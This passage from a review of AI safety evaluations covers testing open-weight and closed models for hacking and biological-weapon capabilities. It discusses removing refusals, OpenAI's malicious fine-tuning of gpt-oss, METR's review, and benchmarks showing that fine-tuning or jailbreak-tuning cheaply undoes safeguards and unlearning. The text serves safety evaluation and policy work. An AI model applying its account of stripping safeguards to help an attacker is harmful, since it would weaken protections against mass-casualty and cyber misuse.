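The figures for the American models are averages over the most capable ones. The institutes' text rounds the two Chinese models' ExploitBench scores to 32% and 24%, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives all three scores to one decimal place. CAISI's own assessment of GLM-5.2 had scored it at 21%, so K3's lead over it is fairly modest. The American lead is much too large to be explained by variation between assessments.

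The comparison is fair on compliance because the American models were tested with their filters off, so blocked requests could not count as failures. Those models may still have refused a few requests because of their training, but that would have lowered their scores and made their lead look smaller than it is. The American scores are also for versions the public can't use, whereas K3's are for a model that helps with these attacks as released.

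K3's scores are only a lower bound on what an attacker could get from it. There were no refusals to remove, so its D and R are about the same on these tasks. But the institutes did not fine-tune it for hacking, which someone with the weights could do. UK AISI / CAISI published their results on July 23, and Moonshot planned to release the weights by July 27. They ran only a selection of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, and capped each network attack at 100 million tokens. A larger budget or a better scaffold might have raised the scores even without training.

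How much training would add is unknown, but it could be a lot if a disputed claim about K3's origins is true. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's model Fable, a practice called distillation. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few examples of such work. K3 could then have learned general programming from Fable without learning how to exploit software, and an attacker might be able to train it to do so. K3's weak hacking scores are poor evidence for the accusation, though, since Moonshot may have put less effort into that skill.

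K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models managed six and seven. Ten attempts are too few to measure reliability well, and the 95% confidence interval for K3's true success rate runs from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who makes twenty independent attempts has an 88% chance of at least one success. Failed attempts have no consequences in this simulation, which has no active defenders or penalty for setting off alerts. A real company might notice the first failure and shut the attacker out.

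K3's score of zero for arbitrary code execution also does not rule out some ability. If the 41 tasks were a random sample of similar flaws, K3 could succeed on about 7% of such flaws and still have a one-in-twenty chance of scoring zero. All 41 flaws are in the same piece of software, so the result may not carry over to easier targets.

K3's results fit an earlier AISI estimate, reported by The Decoder, that open-weight models trail the leading models in hacking by four to seven months. In AISI's internal tests during 2025, the lag was six to ten months. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An attacker who trains an open-weight model for hacking could shorten the lag further.

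### How developers test their closed models

Developers also test closed models with the refusals removed, and they publish some of the results in system cards, which report a new model's safety tests. In July 2026, Anthropic reported how Claude Opus 5 did in a test of harmful influence campaigns. The fully trained model refused to take part, and the helpful-only version, which lacks those refusals, fell well short of the ability needed to run such a campaign on its own. A successful jailbreak would therefore probably unlock little, at least with the tools Anthropic tried. In September, Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 in the same kind of test.

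The results for chemical and biological weapons were less reassuring. In June Anthropic said it was treating Mythos 5 as able to help with known weapons. It judged that the model did not cross the threshold for novel ones, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

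OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses requests for safety reasons, which may have to be a separate variant. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the relevant passage. OpenAI's policy also calls for using the highest available settings and the best scaffolds, and for fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights. OpenAI regards even these results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since people may find better ways to use it after its release.

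System cards also use "without safeguards" in a different sense. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran refusal and jailbreak tests on the main model without the classifiers that protect the public service, to see how well the model's trained refusals worked on their own. A high refusal rate is a good result in that test, but in a test of R it would mean that the evaluator had failed to remove the refusals.

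Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines its critical capability levels by what a model could do "without additional mitigations". That definition requires something close to R but doesn't specify how to measure it, and testing a helpful-only version could give a different answer from testing a service with its filters off. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies the framework to one model. It covers weapons of mass destruction, hacking, AI research and harmful manipulation, and includes an exploratory approach to misalignment. In April 2026 Google DeepMind (2025) added another category, called tracked capability levels, in some of these areas.

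A developer needs R for a closed model partly to decide how strong its safeguards must be. A universal jailbreak that an expert can find in seven hours may be acceptable in a model with little knowledge of pathogens, but not in one that could guide a skilled team.

Employees can also use a closed model without going through the public service, often before its release. OpenAI's framework required safeguards for Astra even during internal use, and the company encrypted its saved copies of the model. The potential harm from a stolen copy depends on R, or on M if the thief can train it further.

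Outsiders can rarely check a developer's figure for R. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* objects that developers measure safety privately, against their own standards, and don't have to publish the results. It calls for open-weight models to be tested before release for how well they resist refusal ablation. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can repeat the measurement. For a closed model, an outside evaluator would need the developer to provide a version with refusals removed, or enough access to make one.

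## Training a model for dangerous skills: OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Removing a model's refusals exposes the dangerous skills it already has, but an attacker who holds the weights can also train it to gain more. To estimate M, the score after training in dangerous skills, the evaluator has to do that training too. OpenAI tried this in 2025, before it released the weights of gpt-oss that August. Wallace and colleagues call their method malicious fine-tuning (MFT). They trained the model to stop refusing and to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, then measured how dangerous it had become.

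OpenAI also tracks a third danger, AI systems that speed up AI research and so improve themselves. Wallace and colleagues did not train for it because gpt-oss was far from the company's threshold and had already been trained extensively on programming and research tasks. They worked with a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two released models.

### The assumed attacker

OpenAI assumed the attacker was a team that knew how to train language models, had good training software and could collect specialist data. The team could spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. A team able to do that would gain little from downloading gpt-oss.

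OpenAI took the role of this attacker, using its own staff and tools. It trained the model with its most effective in-house methods of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has. Few criminal groups could have matched these resources in 2025, so the results are probably close to the most such an attacker could have achieved then, though a later team with better methods could do more.

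Wallace and colleagues published only an outline of their procedure and kept the trained weights private to avoid helping real attackers. Outsiders therefore cannot test the same models and would have to repeat the training to check the scores.

### Removing the refusals

Wallace and colleagues first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on such requests fell almost to zero, and they found that it could keep its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. This is some evidence that the training did not damage the model, but GPQA is multiple-choice and would not reveal a decline in long written answers, which Dombrowski and colleagues saw in their fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B.

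R. Wallace and colleagues tested the refusal-removed version of gpt-oss alongside the released model and the models they trained for biology and hacking, to see how much each step had added.

### Training on biology

For biology, Wallace and colleagues gave the near-final model a web browser and trained it to alternate between reasoning, searching and reading what it found. The model could already use a browser, but they wanted it to search better because OpenAI had found earlier that browsing substantially raises scores on biological risk tests. The training data included public sets of biology and chemistry questions, some of OpenAI's own sets, the browsing tasks OpenAI had used to train its Deep Research product, and the refusal-removal data.

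In early experiments, gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues therefore built a dataset by taking protocols from the internet and having OpenAI's o3 model insert errors. They then trained gpt-oss to find the errors.

They then measured the result with four main tests.

| Test | What it covers | Expert baseline | gpt-oss after training |
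|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers on the five stages of making a biological threat | About 20% | Above the baseline |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | One point above o3 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | Below the baseline |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished protocols that experts have used themselves | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Below the baseline |

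The released model scored zero on the free-response test because it refused to answer, while the trained model scored above the expert baseline. On ProtocolQA, the trained model stayed below 54%, even after training on protocols with planted errors. Wallace and colleagues blocked websites where a model with a browser could have looked up the ProtocolQA answers.

Some expert baselines are harder to beat than others. The 54% on ProtocolQA is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, which four out of five experts would fail to beat. On TroubleshootingBench, which had 12 experts, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score. A model could therefore match a typical expert and still fall below the baseline. The 20% baseline on the free-response test is approximate, and a language model grades the answers against a list of points they should contain. A score above 20% means that gpt-oss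 covered more of the listed points than the experts did, but it doesn't show that the model could guide a novice to a working weapon.

### How much of the gain was skill

Some of the rise from zero to more than 20% on the free-response test came from compliance, because the model answered questions it had previously refused. Since D is zero, all of R counts as safety gap, and only the further rise from R to M could come from training or the browser. The other three tests consist mostly of harmless questions about useful skills, which the released model seldom refused. D and R were therefore close on those tests, so the gains had to come from something other than compliance.

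Wallace and colleagues report that the trained model became more capable at biology, but they attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and to the browser. An attacker could connect a browser to the released model without any training, so fine-tuning accounts for only part of the browser's contribution.

The researchers also checked whether using more computation during the test would raise the scores. They had several copies of the model answer each multiple-choice question independently and counted the most common answer, but this did not improve the scores. Voting can correct random mistakes, but a model that lacks a fact will often choose the same wrong answer each time.

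Wallace and colleagues also checked whether limiting the biology data in gpt-oss's original training had made the model less capable in biology. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved the data from several biology datasets. It had not cut the biology data this way for its closed model o4-mini. Wallace and colleagues removed o4-mini's refusals with the same data they had used on gpt-oss, then compared the two models. gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the data seems to have given little protection. They add that an attacker may not gain much quickly by putting biology data back. The comparison only weakly supports this, because it does not test restoring the most hazardous documents, which OpenAI had filtered out.

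### Training on hacking

For hacking, Wallace and colleagues used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles from security competitions. Each hides a string of text, the flag, which a player can reach only by breaking a code, exploiting a flawed program or solving a similar problem. They trained gpt-oss on 264 challenges at high-school, university and mixed levels, and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. The model could type commands and use standard security tools in a terminal, and it could browse the web.

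The model could use the browser to cheat, since players often publish their solutions online. Wallace and colleagues used o3 to search for sites with solutions and blocked them all. They also blocked pages that contained a flag and, in most cases, pages that contained the name of a challenge. They saw no cheating through the browser afterwards.

Training raised the score on the professional challenges slightly, but the change was within the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues also tested the model on five simulated networks, where an attack required several linked steps. They rated four of the networks easy and one medium. The medium one was an online shop where the attacker had to move between several machines and exploit a series of flaws. Without hints, every model they tried, including o3, scored 0% on these networks.

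That result is good evidence that none of the models could carry out such attacks on its own in 2025, but poor evidence about the effect of training, because a model can improve and still fail the test. For example, a model might have learned to complete four steps of a five-step attack and still have scored zero.

Wallace and colleagues tried other ways to raise the score. They trained gpt-oss to imitate successful solutions by a forerunner of o3, first in their original wording and then as reworded by gpt-oss. They also had the model propose several next commands at each step and choose the best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

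An attacker could also simply keep trying. To estimate how many attempts that would take, they fitted this curve to gpt-oss's scores:

success rate after *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and *α* describes how much each new attempt adds. The attempts are independent if *α* is 1, but later attempts tend to repeat earlier mistakes if it is smaller. In an invented example where *p* is 20%, seven independent attempts would push the success rate above 75%. With *α* at 0.31, it would take about 367.

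Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They call the estimate naive, and it could easily be wrong because it extrapolates from a curve fitted to far fewer attempts. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws on private machines might be able to make hundreds of attempts, but that many would be hard to hide on a live network.

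Repeated attempts also help a hacker more than they would help someone making a biological weapon, because a hacker sees at once which attempt worked. Someone with 367 versions of a protocol for making a biological weapon would have to test them in a lab to find the one without an error.

### Why training helped biology more than hacking

The two main sources of the biology gains, greater compliance and browsing, were of little use for hacking. The released gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests, so training could not make it more compliant. Browsing helped with biology, where an answer may depend on a fact in a paper, but seldom with hacking. Wallace and colleagues found that even after training, the model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and that browsing found information that helped it progress only 4% of the time. Some of that may be due to the blocked sites, although a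 real attacker facing an unfamiliar target would have no published solution either.

The remaining failures came mostly from weaknesses that would affect any long task on a computer, rather than from a lack of security knowledge. The model ran commands that took too long, struggled to parse the output of its tools, ignored hints and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on long computer tasks, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that further training on a few hundred security puzzles made little difference.

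OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot rule out that better training would have worked. OpenAI says its hacking data had many cryptography puzzles and no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. A team with richer data might have found a gain OpenAI missed.

### Comparison with other models

OpenAI compared the trained gpt-oss with o3, which it had judged to be below "High" capability. High is the threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework at which a model could, for instance, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the trained gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it should be below High too.

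In biology, Wallace and colleagues compared the trained gpt-oss with a version of o3 whose refusals had been removed. Gpt-oss scored one point higher on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other three main tests. In hacking, they compared it with the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 except on the simulated networks, where all the models scored zero without hints.

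The trained gpt-oss generally scored below o3 on OpenAI's own biology tests, but on average it did about as well as o3 in tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. Those tests covered dangerous pathogens, laboratory methods, problems in virology experiments and knowledge that only a few specialists have. OpenAI had also treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High for biology in July 2025, so its closed models were already close to the High threshold or over it.

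Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three leading open-weight models of the time: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The trained gpt-oss was generally the most capable at biology, usually by a small margin. It was level with Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek on ProtocolQA, and within the margin of error of all three on the free-response test. Its clearest lead was on TroubleshootingBench, where even the released version beat the others by a statistically significant margin. On SecureBio's tests, it was about three to five points ahead of DeepSeek with browsing. A lead of that size would be three to five questions on SecureBio's virology test, which has 101.

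The other open models had no malicious fine-tuning, so the comparison makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. An attacker who put the same effort into DeepSeek would presumably have raised its score too. This bias strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss added little to what attackers could already download. It doesn't affect estimates of how dangerous the fine-tuned gpt-oss was in absolute terms.

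Wallace and colleagues took two steps to narrow the difference. When the other models refused free-response questions, they used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get answers. To estimate what browsing could add to an open model, they tested Perplexity Deep Research, a product apparently built on DeepSeek R1. Neither step shows how much the other models would have improved with training.

The original abstract said that these results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the version for the 2026 ICLR conference, Wallace and colleagues instead say the results led them to believe that "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". Their evidence is scores on stand-in tests, which measure harm only indirectly.

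### What the study may have missed

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's full ability. Their training sets were fairly small. The software around the model was simple, while other researchers had got better hacking results by having one agent plan and delegate tasks to others. They also did not resume the model's original training on large amounts of text, which might have restored the hazardous knowledge OpenAI had filtered out. All three limitations would make M too low.

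The measurements were uncertain as well. Most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for steps that Wallace and colleagues consider bottlenecks in an attack, and gpt-oss's rank depended on the test. Some margins of error were several percentage points wide, especially in hacking. The scores also leave out practical differences between models, such as how easy each one is to fine-tune or how often it hallucinates. An attacker might prefer a model with a slightly lower score if it is cheaper to train.

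If the training was weak, the test understates what an attacker could do with gpt-oss. It also overstates how much gpt-oss added to what rival models could already do, because those models did not get the same training. Wallace and colleagues expected most differences in set-up to favour gpt-oss, so they were fairly confident in the result whenever another model beat it. They judged the added risk of the release to be small, but warned that a series of such releases could gradually raise the absolute danger.

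### METR's review

OpenAI asked outside reviewers to examine its methods. One was METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR first saw an early draft of the study, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run of the method on o4-mini. It did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights.

OpenAI wanted only recommendations for getting the best performance from the model or adding tests, and they had to be ones it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account of the review before publication. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI did have it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published study.

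METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which mattered because it was the only one of the four biology tests OpenAI used for o3 on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. If trained gpt-oss had passed it, OpenAI would have found it harder to argue that the model was below High. At METR's suggestion, OpenAI checked the test, fixed faults that had made scores too high, and reran every model. The training data with planted protocol errors also addressed one of METR's recommendations.

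Another urgent recommendation was to report refusals before and after training, and to separate failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability. OpenAI responded by publishing graphs that include the model version with only its refusals removed.

OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's own table adds up to eight:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Adopted, by METR's count |
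|---|---|---|
| Getting the most out of the model | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

METR does not explain the difference. OpenAI may have counted METR's request for clear criteria for "High" capability, a recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed. METR wanted to know, for example, which expert baselines a model would have to beat. OpenAI first replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that weighs test results with other evidence. When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

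METR's objection seems right. Setting a threshold before a test prevents a developer from moving it after seeing the score, but outsiders can confirm this only if they know the threshold. Readers of the gpt-oss study can see that the model fell short of experts on ProtocolQA, but not the score at which OpenAI would have withheld the model. METR suggests that developers could at least show concrete thresholds to the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation.

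### How the results have aged

The gpt-oss study covers an open-weight model from August 2025, and open models have improved much since then. The hacking results are probably the most outdated. gpt-oss completed none of five small simulated networks without hints. In July 2026, Kimi K3, which had not been fine-tuned for hacking, completed AISI and CAISI's 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but K3 could clearly sustain a much longer attack.

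Models have also improved in general skill at computer work, and a lack of that skill held gpt-oss back. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has agents complete tasks in a terminal, Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026). Claude Fable 5 scored 84.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 89.5%. According to CBS News, Moonshot claims that K3 beat both of those closed models at rebuilding software projects from scratch, while still trailing the best closed models overall.

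The gpt-oss results therefore don't establish that training in hacking would add little to an open model today. A model that already manages its time and tools well may gain more from security training than gpt-oss did, or it may gain less if its developer has already taught it most of the security skills. An evaluator has to train the newer model to find out.

In biology, the best evidence comes from Meta's Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model released in August 2026 that is small enough to run on a good home computer. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a page that reproduces Meta's description of the model, gives scores on three of the SecureBio tests that OpenAI had used. On the virology test, Muse Glimmer scored 37% and Kimi K3 scored 48%. Wallace and colleagues put the average for human experts at 22%, though on a version that included images. Muse Glimmer also scored 80.2% on ProtocolQA, but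 that score can't be compared with the 54% expert baseline because OpenAI had rewritten the test to require short written answers.

### Later tests of modified models

Wallace and colleagues hoped that other developers would adopt their method. In July 2026 the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab released two open-weight models, Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) credits OpenAI with the framework for this kind of testing and describes "a fine-tuning study to elicit worst-case capabilities". The company fine-tuned its models to comply with harmful requests and tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models, and its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for the smaller model.

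This test is narrower than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines Lab calls the modified models "refusal-suppressed variants" and describes no training in dangerous skills, so the test measures R but not M. The company also published no scores for the modified versions, so readers cannot calculate the safety gap or compare the results with those of gpt-oss. The company had outside help, including from FAR.AI, which tested Inkling's abilities in weapons and hacking before the release.

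Meta's description of its model Muse Glimmer, as reproduced by Unsloth, reports tests of chemical and biological knowledge but mentions no malicious fine-tuning. Meta rated the chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower, partly because Muse Glimmer scored about the same as other models of its size and lower than larger open models such as Kimi K3. Muse Glimmer is broadly weaker than Meta's Muse Spark, so Meta inferred that it could be no more dangerous at hacking and gave it the same hacking rating as Muse Spark.

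The inference is reasonable for the model as delivered, but less reliable for a model that anyone can train further, because a weaker model with specialist training can outperform a stronger one without it. Meta's earlier rating of Muse Spark would cover that possibility only if it left enough margin for the capability an attacker could add through training. A fine-tuning test would have measured that added capability directly, and a model with 30 billion weights is relatively cheap to train.

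Tse and colleagues would require such a test before any open-weight release, because publishing a model's weights in effect releases every version that others might make from them. No developer could test every version, but a serious attempt to build the most dangerous one would at least give a lower bound on how dangerous the worst version could be.

The same reasoning applies to models that work with genetic sequences instead of ordinary language. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) considers an attacker who uses such a model to design viruses or make existing ones more harmful, and who can fine-tune it on public biological data to improve the results. A model that only produces sequences has no conversational refusals to remove, so its D and R are the same, and the evaluator would learn more only by measuring M.

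## Testing whether safeguards and data filtering survive retraining

R and M describe a model after the evaluator has modified it. They don't measure how much work the modification took, which is the part a developer can hope to influence. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a safeguard for open weights can at best make the attack too much work. Some developers train the finished model further to try to make its refusals survive later fine-tuning, or to remove its knowledge of a dangerous subject. Others filter the subject out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

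### From one score to a curve

To measure tamper resistance, an evaluator fine-tunes the model on harmful examples, pauses at intervals to test it on the dangerous tasks, and plots the scores against the amount of training. The curve starts at D, and the evaluator looks at how soon it rises as well as how high.

Evaluators can measure training in steps, tokens or money. In one step, the training program processes a batch of examples and adjusts the weights once. A batch may hold four examples or a thousand, so 500 steps in one study can be less training than 50 in another. Counting tokens avoids that problem, but a larger model needs more computation per token. Money is closest to what an attacker cares about, though the cost of computing leaves out the work of finding the data. Casper and colleagues list the lack of an agreed measure among the reasons tampering tests are hard to compare.

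Measuring harm only at the end of fine-tuning can miss most of a safeguard's effect. Suppose two models both have a harm score of 0.05 before fine-tuning and 0.85 after 1,000 steps. Model A's score jumps to 0.85 at step 10, while model B's stays low until step 900. A before-and-after test would rate them the same.

*TamperTest* presents a testing framework that follows the model through the whole fine-tuning run and condenses the result into one number, the tamper resistance integral. An integral is the area under a curve. A simple score of this kind would be the average harm over the run:

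average harm = (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *h*(*t*) d*t*

Here *h*(*t*) is the harm score after *t* steps and *T* is the length of the run. Over 1,000 steps, model A averages 0.84 and model B 0.13. If the evaluator continues to 10,000 steps, the averages become 0.85 and 0.78, and B's advantage almost disappears. The average means little unless the evaluator also reports *T*, and the full curve is more useful still.

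The curve also gives some evidence of whether the safeguard suppressed a skill or kept the model from learning it. If training only suppressed the skill, the weights still contain most of what the skill needs, and a few dozen training steps may restore it. If the model never learned the skill, the score rises only as fast as the attacker's data supplies the missing knowledge. A slow rise doesn't prove that the model lacked the skill, though, because the evaluator may have chosen poor training settings.

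A more direct test is to fine-tune the model on only part of the subject. An evaluator could split 1,000 dangerous facts into two halves, chosen so that knowing one half doesn't help with the other, and fine-tune the model on the first half. If the model then does well on the second half, it cannot have learned those answers from the fine-tuning data, so they must already have been in the weights. If it improves only on the first half, the second half was probably missing from the weights.

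### How long unlearning lasts

Unlearning is extra training meant to make a finished model lose its knowledge of one subject and keep everything else. An unlearned model may try to answer a dangerous question and get it wrong, whereas an ordinary model would refuse. When tested as delivered, an unlearned model can look just like one that never learned the subject.

Che and colleagues found that the resemblance is superficial. They tried eleven attacks on versions of Llama 3 8B that had gone through various unlearning methods. Five attacks used only the model's input, and six changed its weights or internal states. Fine-tuning undid state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps. That is almost certainly too little training to teach a model a science, so the knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

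Che and colleagues also found that the success rate of tampering attacks on a model predicted how well it would withstand input-based attacks that they had kept out of the analysis. The predictions tended to overstate what those input-based attacks would achieve. This makes sense if both kinds of attack use the same leftover ability, and it supports using R as a rough ceiling on jailbreaks of a closed model. However, the evidence comes mainly from variants of one small model.

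Other research on unlearning has had similar results. Casper and colleagues conclude from many studies that a few dozen steps of adversarial fine-tuning have consistently undone the best methods. Papers that propose a defence often report that it survived thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack the same kind of defence, the longest that Casper and colleagues know of one lasting is several hundred steps. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

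Some researchers have tried to plant false beliefs about hazardous procedures in models rather than erase the true ones. Casper and colleagues report that these edits generalise unreliably and can disturb related beliefs. A planted error would also complicate testing the model as delivered, because the model would give a confident, detailed answer that only an expert could recognise as wrong.

### Searching for the worst case

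*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, none larger than 8 billion weights. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that other researchers had already hardened. Two kinds of tampering fine-tuned the model on harmless data, as an honest user might, and six fine-tuned it on harmful data. The ninth altered the model's internal states without changing its weights.

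For each attack on each model, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Hossain and colleagues kept the combination that produced the most harmful answers among those that lowered the model's score by no more than 10% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. An automatic grader, StrongREJECT, rated each answer from 0 to 1 based on whether it complied with the request and how specific and convincing it was.

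The 10% limit excludes attacks that make the model compliant by badly damaging it. Without the limit, the search for maximum harm cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. The limit is a share of the starting score, so a model that starts at 45% may fall to 40.5%. Hossain and colleagues used 560 of the test's questions, so a score of 45% has a margin of error of about four points either way. That is nearly as large as the permitted 4.5-point loss, so chance may have decided some close cases.

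All 21 models failed, with harm scores above 0.74 under the worst attack. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. These scores need to be compared with those from before tampering, because some of these models were never very safe. Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, already scored 0.64.

Jailbreak-tuning fine-tunes a model on harmful requests worded like jailbreaks. A form of it was the most damaging method on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. Plain fine-tuning on harmful data averaged 0.82, so an evaluator with a small budget would lose little by running only that, as long as the evaluator still searches over settings.

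Among the five hardened models, the one hardened with a method called TAR did best, with a worst-case harm score 0.12 below that of the undefended model. But even before any attack, it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored about 45%. Roughly eight points of that 27-point gap came from not following the required answer format, and the rest came from wrong answers. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, so a model that has lost this much ability may score as less harmful partly because its answers are worse.

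Hossain and colleagues applied seven published defences to each of three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving general ability. A workshop abstract from the same project, *TamperBench*, describes the defence Triplet as often the most robust, but the full paper's abstract does not. In a few preliminary runs, larger models were no safer. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Llama 3 70B Instruct had a harm score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version.

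The study's main scores give the worst outcome of each attack but don't show how the outcome changes as training continues. A defence that forced the attacker to train ten times longer would therefore score about the same as one that did nothing. The TamperTest approach would show the delay, but a single run with badly chosen settings could make a safeguard look strong only because the attack was weak. A good test would first search for the strongest attack, then plot its results over the course of training.

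### How a test can flatter a defence

The people who invent a defence usually publish the first test of it. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested published defences that, according to their inventors, survived fine-tuning. Small changes to the test were enough to make the defences fail. These included slightly different training settings, a different prompt format, and a different random seed, which determines, among other things, the order in which the model sees the training examples.

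An attacker has no reason to stop after one failed run. Suppose a defence holds under 90% of reasonable combinations of fine-tuning settings. A researcher who tests one combination will probably report success, but someone who tries 40 unrelated combinations has about a 1.5% chance of seeing the defence hold every time (0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015). Researchers should judge the defence against the attacker's best run, because the attacker can discard the others.

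The strength of the attack matters even more than the settings. Hossain and colleagues showed this by running a weak and a strong fine-tuning attack against the same two defences. The weak attack had at most 64 steps, and only 2% of its data was harmful. To give the defences a better chance, they also tuned the defences' own settings against the weak attack.

| Defence and model | Harm after weak attack, standard settings | Harm after weak attack, tuned settings | Harm after strong attack |
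|---|---|---|---|
| Booster on Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 | At least 0.82 |
| Booster on Llama 3 8B | 0.56 | 0.41 | At least 0.82 |
| TAR-V on Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 | At least 0.82 |

A paper that reported only the weak attack in the first row could present Booster as a near-complete success. That result would be relevant to a developer who lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers and screens their data, since a customer might get only a little harmful material past the screening. It would not apply to someone who has downloaded the weights and can train on entirely harmful data.

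Safeguards built to survive fine-tuning can also fail against changes that need no training at all, as *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports.

### Filtered language models

All of these defences try to control knowledge that the model already has. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead filtered text on dual-use biology out of the training data before training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens.

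The filtered models substantially resisted this training, and did so for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after the initial training. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but also that it removed many harmless documents. Developers can't easily correct a bad filter because they may discover the problem only at the end of a long training run and then have to start again.

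Ten thousand steps sounds like a serious obstacle, but the computing is cheap. Training a model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so the full attack needs about

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

An H100, a common data-centre chip for AI, would need about nine hours for this if it sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Renting one for that long at a few dollars an hour would cost tens of dollars. Casper and colleagues give a cost of the same order of magnitude for attacks of thousands of steps.

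If filtering protects a model, it does so mostly because an attacker has to find the data. Three hundred million tokens is roughly two thousand books. A skilled biologist might assemble a smaller, better collection, but a novice might not know which papers to include. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether collecting the data would be a meaningful bottleneck.

An attacker may not have to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still answer biothreat questions when they gave it the relevant text, such as a scientific paper. A search tool could supply the same material. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model ignorant of a subject would search it badly, since human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, but they know of no direct test on large models. Evaluators should therefore test filtered models on the dangerous tasks with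 a search tool as well as after fine-tuning.

### A filtered biology model

BioRiskEval, the framework behind *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, produced a much less encouraging result with Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA. The tested version has 7 billion weights, about as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and its developers had excluded viruses that infect humans from the training data.

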